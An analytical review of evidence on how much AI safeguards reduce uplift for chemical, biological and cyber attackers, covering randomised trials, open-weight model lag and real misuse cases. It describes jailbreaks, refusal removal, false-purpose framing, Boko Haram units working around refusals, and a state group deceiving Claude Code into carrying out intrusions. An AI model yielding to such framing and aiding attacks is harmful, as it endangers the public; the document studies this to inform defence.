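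A safeguard can remove only uplift, the gap in success rates between people with a model and people with the internet alone. If 10% of novices finish a task with the internet alone and 12% finish with a model that answers everything, a perfect safeguard would prevent two successes per hundred attempts. The gap sets this limit only if the model in the trial had no safeguards. Otherwise, it measures how much help got past them. A trial with three groups (internet only, guarded model, unguarded model) would measure a safeguard's benefit directly, but such trials are rare.

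*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) surveys past work and reports that two early trials, RAND's in 2024 with 15 teams and OpenAI's with 50 experts and 50 students, found no statistically significant benefit from AI in planning biological attacks. Both used models that are now several generations old.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

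The largest public trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks.

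The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three model the core of reverse genetics, in which a laboratory builds a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again when they failed.

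The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The trial therefore roughly measures the most that classifiers could have prevented among people like the participants.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
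| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The ratio divides the AI group's success rate by the internet group's. None of the differences is statistically significant. On the main outcome, finishing all three core tasks, five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with AI. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9. A perfect safeguard would have prevented no completions if the true difference were −1.4, and about 7 per 100 novices if it were at the top of the interval.

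However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because the tasks were much harder for novices than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

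Some results also suggested a modest benefit from AI. The AI group got further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group grew cells successfully, a significant difference. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

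The six days matter because, in Clymer and colleagues' formula, a model adds to risk only by saving attackers time.

Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a lone attacker would have to find or build. On the other hand, participants couldn't study at home, and they worked for an hourly wage and a bonus rather than out of conviction. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. Anderson warned about this kind of arrangement, but the researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

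### Written questions and code

A trial of work done entirely on a computer found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on problems from eight sets of tests. Ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without.

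Novices with AI were about 17% accurate, compared with about 5% for those without, so AI slightly more than tripled accuracy. The reported figure of "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds.

The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. In virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. On practical questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts still did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the comparison favors the novices. It also doesn't show how well the experts would have done with AI.

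On the longest task, a virology design problem that took up to 13 hours, the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers suspect AI didn't help because they had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on. If so, AI may have helped on the other tests largely by finding and explaining the right source. The result is uncertain, though, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out part of the problem.

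AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. The novices also couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

In one coding task, novices had to work out how to get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers run to catch dangerous requests. Every novice scored zero, with or without AI. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the task, found that every AI agent it tested did better on it than the median expert. Some AI systems had the ability, but the novices didn't manage to draw on it. Trials of novices may therefore understate the uplift that people would get from agents that need less skill to use.

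### What participants said about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite safeguards. They infer that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of AI in biology.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because nobody asked the participants about safeguards. They wrote at least a paragraph of comments after each task, and an AI system later searched those comments for complaints about refusals and filters. It found none in the comments of 89.6% of participants. They did have a chance to complain, since one suggested topic was when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating. But the figure doesn't distinguish people who never met a refusal from those who got past one or didn't bother to mention it.

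The labels may also be unreliable. The label "LLM refusal" appears for 25% of people who used AI, but also for 22% of the control group, who had no AI model. The published list of definitions doesn't include that label, so it may have meant something else.

The paper also does not say which safeguards were running. Participants used the models through a special research tool, which may not have had the same protections as the public products. Some protections were evidently active, because when the researchers gave the virology design problem to four models without a human user, two of them refused most or all of the requests. Participants who were refused could switch to another model in the same tool. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting AI models, which a typical novice would lack. The questions read like a hard biology exam and stated no harmful purpose for a model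 to detect.

The trial shows that whatever safeguards were in place still allowed substantial help with difficult biology. It can't show how much help the safeguards blocked, because no group used models without them.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that refusals may deter people less than plausible wrong answers would. After a refusal, a determined user knows to look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer can waste weeks of their time. Wrong answers would also harm honest users, since a student whose question resembled a dangerous one would get false information without warning.

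### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two trials' results, because both used similar ones, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and, for some participants, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If anything, the laboratory group had the advantage, because it got newer models as companies released them and no classifiers blocked its requests.

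A better explanation is that laboratory work takes skills that text conveys poorly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep them free of contamination. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

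But the need for manual skill can't fully explain the results. Of all the tasks, specialists had expected growing cells to depend most on learning from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. DNA assembly went badly partly because of its written component. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it got the right materials at about the same rate as everyone else.

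The longer time allowed in the laboratory trial may also have narrowed the gap between people with AI and people with only the internet. Participants in the computer-based trial usually had 90 minutes for a question, too little for a novice to learn virology from search results. Laboratory participants had eight weeks, in which someone with only the internet could catch up.

The trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored separate answers, while Hong and colleagues' main outcome required success at three difficult tasks. A large gain in accuracy on separate answers can still produce few finished projects. Suppose a project needs five correct answers in a row, each with the same chance of being right as the human pathogen questions. A novice without AI would succeed about once in 80,000 tries, and a novice with AI about once in 80. AI would make success a thousand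 times more likely, but in a trial with 77 people in each group, probably at most two would succeed. The odds are better in real projects, because people can check their work and try again.

Finally, many people used the models poorly. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with a failing experiment. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve results.

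The two trials suggest that safeguards matter more for some attackers than for others. A determined novice who has to do the laboratory work alone probably gained little from the models of mid-2025, so blocking those models would have prevented little. Someone who needed help with design, analysis or programming had more to gain. The clearest example might be a specialist who has a laboratory and is skilled at laboratory work but has no experience of computational biology, though neither trial gave AI to anyone like that.

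The laboratory result is also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Robots could make up for some of the manual skill that novices lack. In three laboratory experiments by Liu and colleagues, a liquid-handling robot followed instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. DNA assembly was the one task at which the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial did worse than the internet group. Robots help only people who can get access to them, so they would probably help organised groups and specialists with a workplace laboratory before novices at home.

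### Attack plans before and after a safeguard

In the largest later trial, Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Outside the nuclear group, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Most played a lone attacker with $7,500 to spend. One group used an unreleased AI model from the start, and another used only ordinary internet search. A third wrote a plan with search on one day and revised it with the model on another. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

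The researchers set a strict standard in advance. They counted uplift only if AI improved a score for both new and revised plans, and if each improvement was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and by a small margin. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. Smaller gains could have gone uncounted. In chemistry, AI's help with revising the practical, non-scientific side of a plan came close to the threshold.

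The specialists also judged that the AI had given instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, though neither field met the standard for uplift. An adversarial test that counted expert-level answers would have indicated a serious problem in both fields.

Amazon then added training data aimed at the radiological problem, updated its content filter and repeated the evaluation. The new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging, and of these studies, this one is the closest to a before-and-after trial of a safeguard. But the paper gives no figures for the retest, and a small drop can bring a score from slightly above a threshold to below it. The participants were also recruits playing a part, so their results are a poor guide to what an attacker with a purchased jailbreak could get.

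Gupta and colleagues' survey lists an older trial that came closer to the three-group design. In this 2024 Anthropic study, 30 experts worked in three groups. The study tested the normal version of Claude 3 and a version trained to be helpful without the usual limits, and found no significant uplift. With about ten people in each group, it could have detected only a very large effect. If even the version without the usual limits gave no uplift, Claude 3's safeguards had no uplift to remove, but that conclusion would apply only to a model from early 2024.

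In 2025 Anthropic ran a small trial of how much its models helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, with eight to ten people per group. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Zhang and colleagues, such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections.

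Using benchmarks instead of human participants would make it much cheaper to compare safeguards. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested combinations of models and added filters on biology questions. Two of the six combinations in the main test met the study's standard for blocking risky questions more often than harmless ones without refusing too many legitimate requests. In both, the result came from refusals by the same underlying Claude model, and the added filters contributed nothing. Mahato says that the study doesn't measure what people can do or any reduction in biological risk.

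### Evidence from hacking

There is less evidence about people using AI to hack. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 participants who used AI in a contest of security puzzles. Twenty-two had little or no expertise and only three rated as experts, too few to tell whether AI helps experts more than beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who worked with a system of AI agents. A case study of one person can suggest how AI helps beginners but can't measure how much it helps them.

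The biology trials offer some indirect guidance on hacking. Most hacking happens on a computer, so the trial of written and coding tasks is probably a closer parallel than the laboratory trial. Hackers don't need laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive, and they can often test code within seconds and ask the model to fix it. Safeguards against hacking may therefore have more uplift to remove than safeguards against biological weapons, at least among novices. This is an inference from other fields, and a randomised trial of hacking could overturn it.

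### Attackers the trials leave out

The trials include almost no casual users. Gupta and colleagues excluded people without relevant training from every field except nuclear smuggling, reasoning that such people couldn't act on a model's instructions. That is plausible and supports treating a casual user's uplift as close to zero, but it is an assumption. The ten people who answered written questions in Zhang and colleagues' trial were also biology novices, but unlike casual users, they were paid and spent two months on the work.

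The trials cover determined novices best, but the participants were only stand-ins, mostly students and paid testers who had no wish to hurt anyone and no reason to carry on for months after the trial ended. The trials can estimate how much a model helps someone who keeps working, but not how many attackers would keep working, which is also an input to Clymer and colleagues' formula.

No trial here has compared biology specialists using models from 2025 or later with similar specialists using only the internet. The 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic trials included experts but tested much weaker models. Gupta and colleagues deliberately left experts out, arguing that experts could already plan an attack and that including them would confuse existing skill with help from AI. The first argument overlooks specialists who are stuck on a single step. The second is weak because random assignment would balance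 existing skill between the groups.

The only evidence on organised groups comes from RAND's 15 teams, which planned attacks on paper with models from the summer of 2023. None of these trials has tested a group that divides the laboratory work among its members, buys equipment and hires someone to get past the safeguards. Such a group could combine one member's practical skill with AI help on everything else, so adding up the results of people who worked alone would probably underestimate what the group could do.

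None of the trials includes state-backed teams. A realistic trial of such a team would need a government to lend its weapons scientists for months, and that government would almost certainly classify the results.

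## What attackers can get from other models and public sources

Most of the human trials compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. Real attackers can also try a different model. Counterfactual availability is what attackers could still get if one model refused them. Blocking an answer reduces risk only if they can't get an equally useful one elsewhere about as easily.

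In the worked example for Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, an attacker needs 100 answers. Getting them takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant, and 45 days if each answer also takes 2 hours of evasion. If the attacker could instead spend 5 days setting up an open-weight model that gives 4 useful answers a day, the work would take 30 days, so a sensible attacker would ignore the guarded assistant. The safeguard would then delay this attacker by 10 days instead of 25. It would cut the number of novices who finish by 28% instead of 57%, and the number of organised groups by about 5% instead of 13%. Making the safeguard ten times harder to evade would not change these figures, because attackers would already be using the open-weight model.

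### Facts and working guidance

Help with a difficult project can be scarce even when every fact involved is public. Someone has to choose between sources that disagree, adapt the method to the equipment at hand and work out why the last attempt failed. A common objection to safeguards is that everything a model could tell a terrorist is already online, which is largely true of isolated facts but may not be true of this kind of help.

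Klempner (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a reader can't learn from a bomb-making manual why their own circuit isn't working, but an AI model may be able to help. Klempner works for Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety. In February 2026, its testers played lone attackers and used only ordinary conversation. One model kept helping throughout a 54-page session. Alice's specialists checked whether answers were accurate and usable, but Klempner reports no comparison with what the same person could have done with a search engine.

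Long conversations with a model help only if its advice is right. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed transcripts from the eight-week laboratory trial, in which the models often gave wrong advice, and found that models from 2026 were more accurate. So withholding a model's guidance probably achieved little in 2025, and would achieve more now if attackers couldn't get that guidance elsewhere.

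### Answers compared with a web search

The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism has tried to measure how much AI answers add to a web search. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the first results in July, and *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains the method. The testers sent 27 models nearly 2,500 requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. They made each request once, in English, without a jailbreak or a follow-up. For comparison, software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time.

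About a third of the models' answers gave useful help beyond what the searches found. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they began with a refusal but then gave the content. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and with 42% when the testers presented the same requests as research.

An attacker can get from 17% to 42% by lying once about their purpose. A safeguard that relies on the user's stated purpose will stop some casual users who type threats into a chatbot, but hardly anyone who has spent a week planning.

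The one-third figure is an average over 27 models. Fifteen of them gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave answers accurate and detailed enough to act on. An attacker needs only one such model, though finding it takes some trial and error.

The test probably understates what a persistent user could get, since the testers asked each question only once. But an answer can be better than a search result without bringing anyone closer to an attack, as the chemical plans in Gupta and colleagues' trial showed.

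Tech Against Terrorism later tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is harsh for judging a single product, but reasonable for judging whether an attacker could find help somewhere.

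### Marginal risk and its critics

Tech Against Terrorism used only web searches as its baseline, not other AI models. If ten models give the same useful answer, each offers an attacker more than a search would, but blocking one does almost nothing to stop an attacker who can use the other nine.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were interested in marginal risk, the risk that open-weight models add to what existing technology already allows. Their framework has six steps:

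1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They concluded that the research then available was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

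In August 2025, OpenAI made this kind of comparison for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. Even that version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level the company classes as "High" for biological risk.

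The framework can go wrong if every developer measures itself only against its rivals. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each raises a novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points over the best model before it. Each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have raised the chance by 1 percentage point. Or suppose two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards. Either can say that adding safeguards would achieve nothing because attackers would switch to the other's model, but if both added them, attackers would have neither model to turn to.

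The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A company that acts alone should ask what difference its own safeguard makes, because withholding something that is freely available elsewhere annoys honest users without protecting anyone. A government that can regulate every company should ask what would happen if they all acted. Measuring every release against an absolute limit or a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, can prevent the drift. OpenAI's comparison partly did this, since o3 was below a fixed level of risk. The choice of baseline was also in dispute when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026.

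### Open-weight substitutes

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, is an example of how little effort a substitute can take. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of the model on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The testers then tried three jailbreaks that need no expertise in machine learning.

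| Attacker's effort | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|
| About 15 minutes | 100% |
| About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Somebody had already posted the 15-minute jailbreak on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. In the worked example, a single 15-minute delay would reduce the number of novices who finish by about 0.1%. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues did not compare its answers with web search results, so their test measures how easily people can get answers, but not how much those answers add.

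Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also remove its refusals altogether instead of jailbreaking it. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's test before its refusals were removed and about 3 afterwards. Once one person has altered a model, others can download that version. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the hosting site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one such method, up from about 600 in 2024.

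Those numbers are little help in judging danger, because a model that never refuses can still contain very little knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B was a small, old model by 2026. Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. Hadley says removing them is harder with larger models, though researchers have done it with a model that has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

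Developers could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that could be misused. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that this worked well in models that analyse proteins, but that further training could undo it.

### How long a capability stays scarce

A strong safeguard on a closed model can keep a new ability scarce only until an open-weight model catches up. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards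 and Emberson, 2026), also from Epoch AI, measured the gap in general ability, as did CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Comparison | Open-weight models tested | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
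| Lee and Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Edwards and Emberson, general ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |

On the latest estimate, a perfect safeguard keeps a new hacking ability scarce for about half a year. As closed models keep improving, their safeguards limit access to roughly the last six months of progress at any given time.

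The gap between models on the hardest tasks can be much larger than the average lag. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release openly (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. The best closed models gained the most serious kind of control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

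The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker who can't do the same may already get more from Kimi K3 than from a better model that keeps refusing.

Older abilities can be dangerous too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. Open models are also cheap to use. A long run on the simulated network cost UK AISI about $85 with either of two Claude models. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

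There seems to be no comparable estimate for biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. Based on the lag in general ability, open models may be four to six months behind in biology, but this is a rough guess. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded models' answers to one legitimate laboratory question. Two open models scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one person can't establish a lag, but it does show that an open model's answer is sometimes just as good. SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability in GPT-6.2 Astra, and if closed models stop improving in biology, open ones have time to catch up.

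### Who can switch

A casual user can open another chatbot in a minute, and some closed models are much easier to jailbreak than others. Most casual users probably wouldn't bother, and those who did would gain little they could use.

Determined novices can switch between online services just as easily, but they would struggle to run the best open models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so a novice at home would have to use a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A safeguard may therefore keep an ability from this novice for up to a year, compared with about six months for someone who can use large servers.

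Hadley calls a model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". The barrier disappears once somebody with enough computers lets anyone with an account use a large model whose refusals have been removed.

Organised groups can pay for a malicious service built on an uncensored open model, or hire someone to set one up. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found more than 11,000 uncensored models and describes how criminals increasingly use uncensored open models to power such services. Customers don't need jailbreaking skill or their own server. Terrorist groups may be slower to adopt these models. The Express Tribune reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of such groups using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

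Skilled specialists often don't need an AI model for routine work, because they have their own training and colleagues. When they do use one, an older open model may help them more than it would help a novice, since they can recognise its mistakes. However, Klempner argues that open models are furthest behind on very hard problems, so refusing a specialist who is stuck on one could do more good than refusing many novices.

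State-backed teams can run any open model and train it further on their own data, and many have experts who can work without one. A safeguard on a closed model can deny them only what open models can't yet do, such as the 20 Chrome attacks that Kimi K3 could not carry out.

### Whether delay is worth having

A lag of six months can keep reducing risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm attackers could do with the best unguarded models doubles every year. If attackers are always limited to abilities six months old, they can do about 29% less harm at any given time. The reduction would be 44% with a lag of ten months and 21% with a lag of four. The benefit lasts as long as models keep improving and the lag persists.

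Having to switch models may also make some people give up. Klempner claims that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles, and that moving to an open model and learning to jailbreak it is enough to double the effort. In the earlier example, switching lengthened the work from 20 days to 30, so by this rule a third of attackers would drop out, close to the 28% calculated for novices. But the rule also gives a third for organised groups, while the example's assumption about their patience gave about 5%, and it seems unlikely that a well-funded organisation would give up at the same rate as a lone teenager.

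UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. This works best for software, where a company can fix a flaw and send the fix to everyone. Six months is much less useful against a biological weapon, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer.

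The case against delay is that the attackers who matter most can wait. A state-backed team that plans to spend five years on a weapon loses little if its tools are six months old. Many defenders also can't move quickly enough to use the extra time. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents hacked it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions of others. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can. If so, many hospitals will still be unprepared after a six-month delay.

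Strict safeguards also push honest users towards open models. The biologists whom Claude Opus 5.5 refused got good answers from other models within half an hour. An attacker who made the same switch and ran the model privately would also avoid the monitoring that might have led to an investigation.

Whether the delay justifies these drawbacks depends partly on how long open models take to match closed ones, which no closed developer controls. If a company openly released a model as good as the best closed ones, the delay would end for every ability that model had, and nobody could recall the files.

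## What real attackers have done when safeguards stood in the way

Interviews, company investigations and court files describe some of what happened when terrorists, spies, criminals and lone attackers used commercial AI models. The important facts in each case are which safeguard the attackers met, whether it stopped, slowed or exposed them, what they did next, and what they would have managed without the model. The last is usually a guess, because there is no identical attack without AI to compare.

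### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria with two rival factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Her study, "God has helped us, and so will AI", came out on 10 July 2026 and takes its title from a former commander's words, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

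HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* details her findings. Both factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons, planning and reviews of past attacks. Each had a specialist unit behind the front line that queried the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and passed their questions up. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the laptops used in training had VPN and encryption software.

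The models sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but former members called these refusals manageable. Trained users worked around them or, when they couldn't, asked the outside trainers. If a company blocked an account or it became risky to use, they switched to another. A refusal therefore delayed the group for about as long as it took to reach someone with more skill. HSToday doesn't mention any case where a refusal or a blocked account exposed someone to the authorities. A lone novice with no trainer to call would have found the same refusals harder to get around.

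How much the models helped is unclear. Former members described more powerful explosives and smaller, better-coordinated units. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and later learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. But the study doesn't measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Boko Haram was already an experienced armed group, and Juelich notes that AI skills reached it through the same routes as weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics. Some of what the fighters credit to chatbots may have come from the people who introduced the chatbots to them.

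The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you," and "AI gives you accuracy." The fighter may have been wrong about the accuracy, but if models do prevent accidents, they keep skilled bomb-makers alive. Clymer and colleagues' formula would miss this effect because it counts only the time a model saves.

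Published accounts disagree about the dates, which matter for judging the safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although some described training sessions as late as 2025. Whichever account is right, much of what they described happened before Anthropic introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Those classifiers targeted chemical and biological weapons, whereas Boko Haram wanted help with conventional ones. In September 2026, Anthropic described its classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development as a recent addition.

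The study is good evidence that refusal training and scattered account blocks, as they stood around 2024, did not stop an organised group with money and outside help. It is weak evidence about newer safeguards, because it does not test whether the group's methods would work against the latest ones.

### A state-backed hacking campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the victims included government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

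The operators chose the strategy and left most of the work to Claude, which searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and other credentials, moved through the victims' networks, and packaged tens of thousands of internal records. A person then directed the final download.

The group got past the first safeguard, refusal training, by lying about who they were. Monitoring exposed them, but only after they had entered some of the networks. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts, and told victims and the authorities.

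What the group did after its accounts were banned isn't public, but Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the group's way of working had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One of these attackers was a Russian-speaking espionage team that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The team's software automatically rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security products began to detect them.

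A state-backed team could have run the 2025 campaign by hand. The campaign used existing open-source tools, and Guru and colleagues counted 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk had used. Anthropic also said in its original announcement that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, so its output needed checking. AI most likely helped by letting one team attack more targets at once. This fits Murray and colleagues' estimate that AI did not raise the most capable states' chance of success at espionage. Automation of this kind would increase N, the number of attempts in the sum from the first section, even if the uplift per attempt were zero.

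### Criminals, propagandists and stolen keys

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several cases where it is fairly clear what a safeguard did. The last column of the table is inference, because the company had no comparison group.

| Attacker | What the safeguard did | How the attacker responded | Likely alternative to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Refused nine in ten openly malicious requests | Disguised the work, with more success | Slower coding |
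| Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic | Refused to name real people as militants | Cited anonymous sources instead | Human writers |
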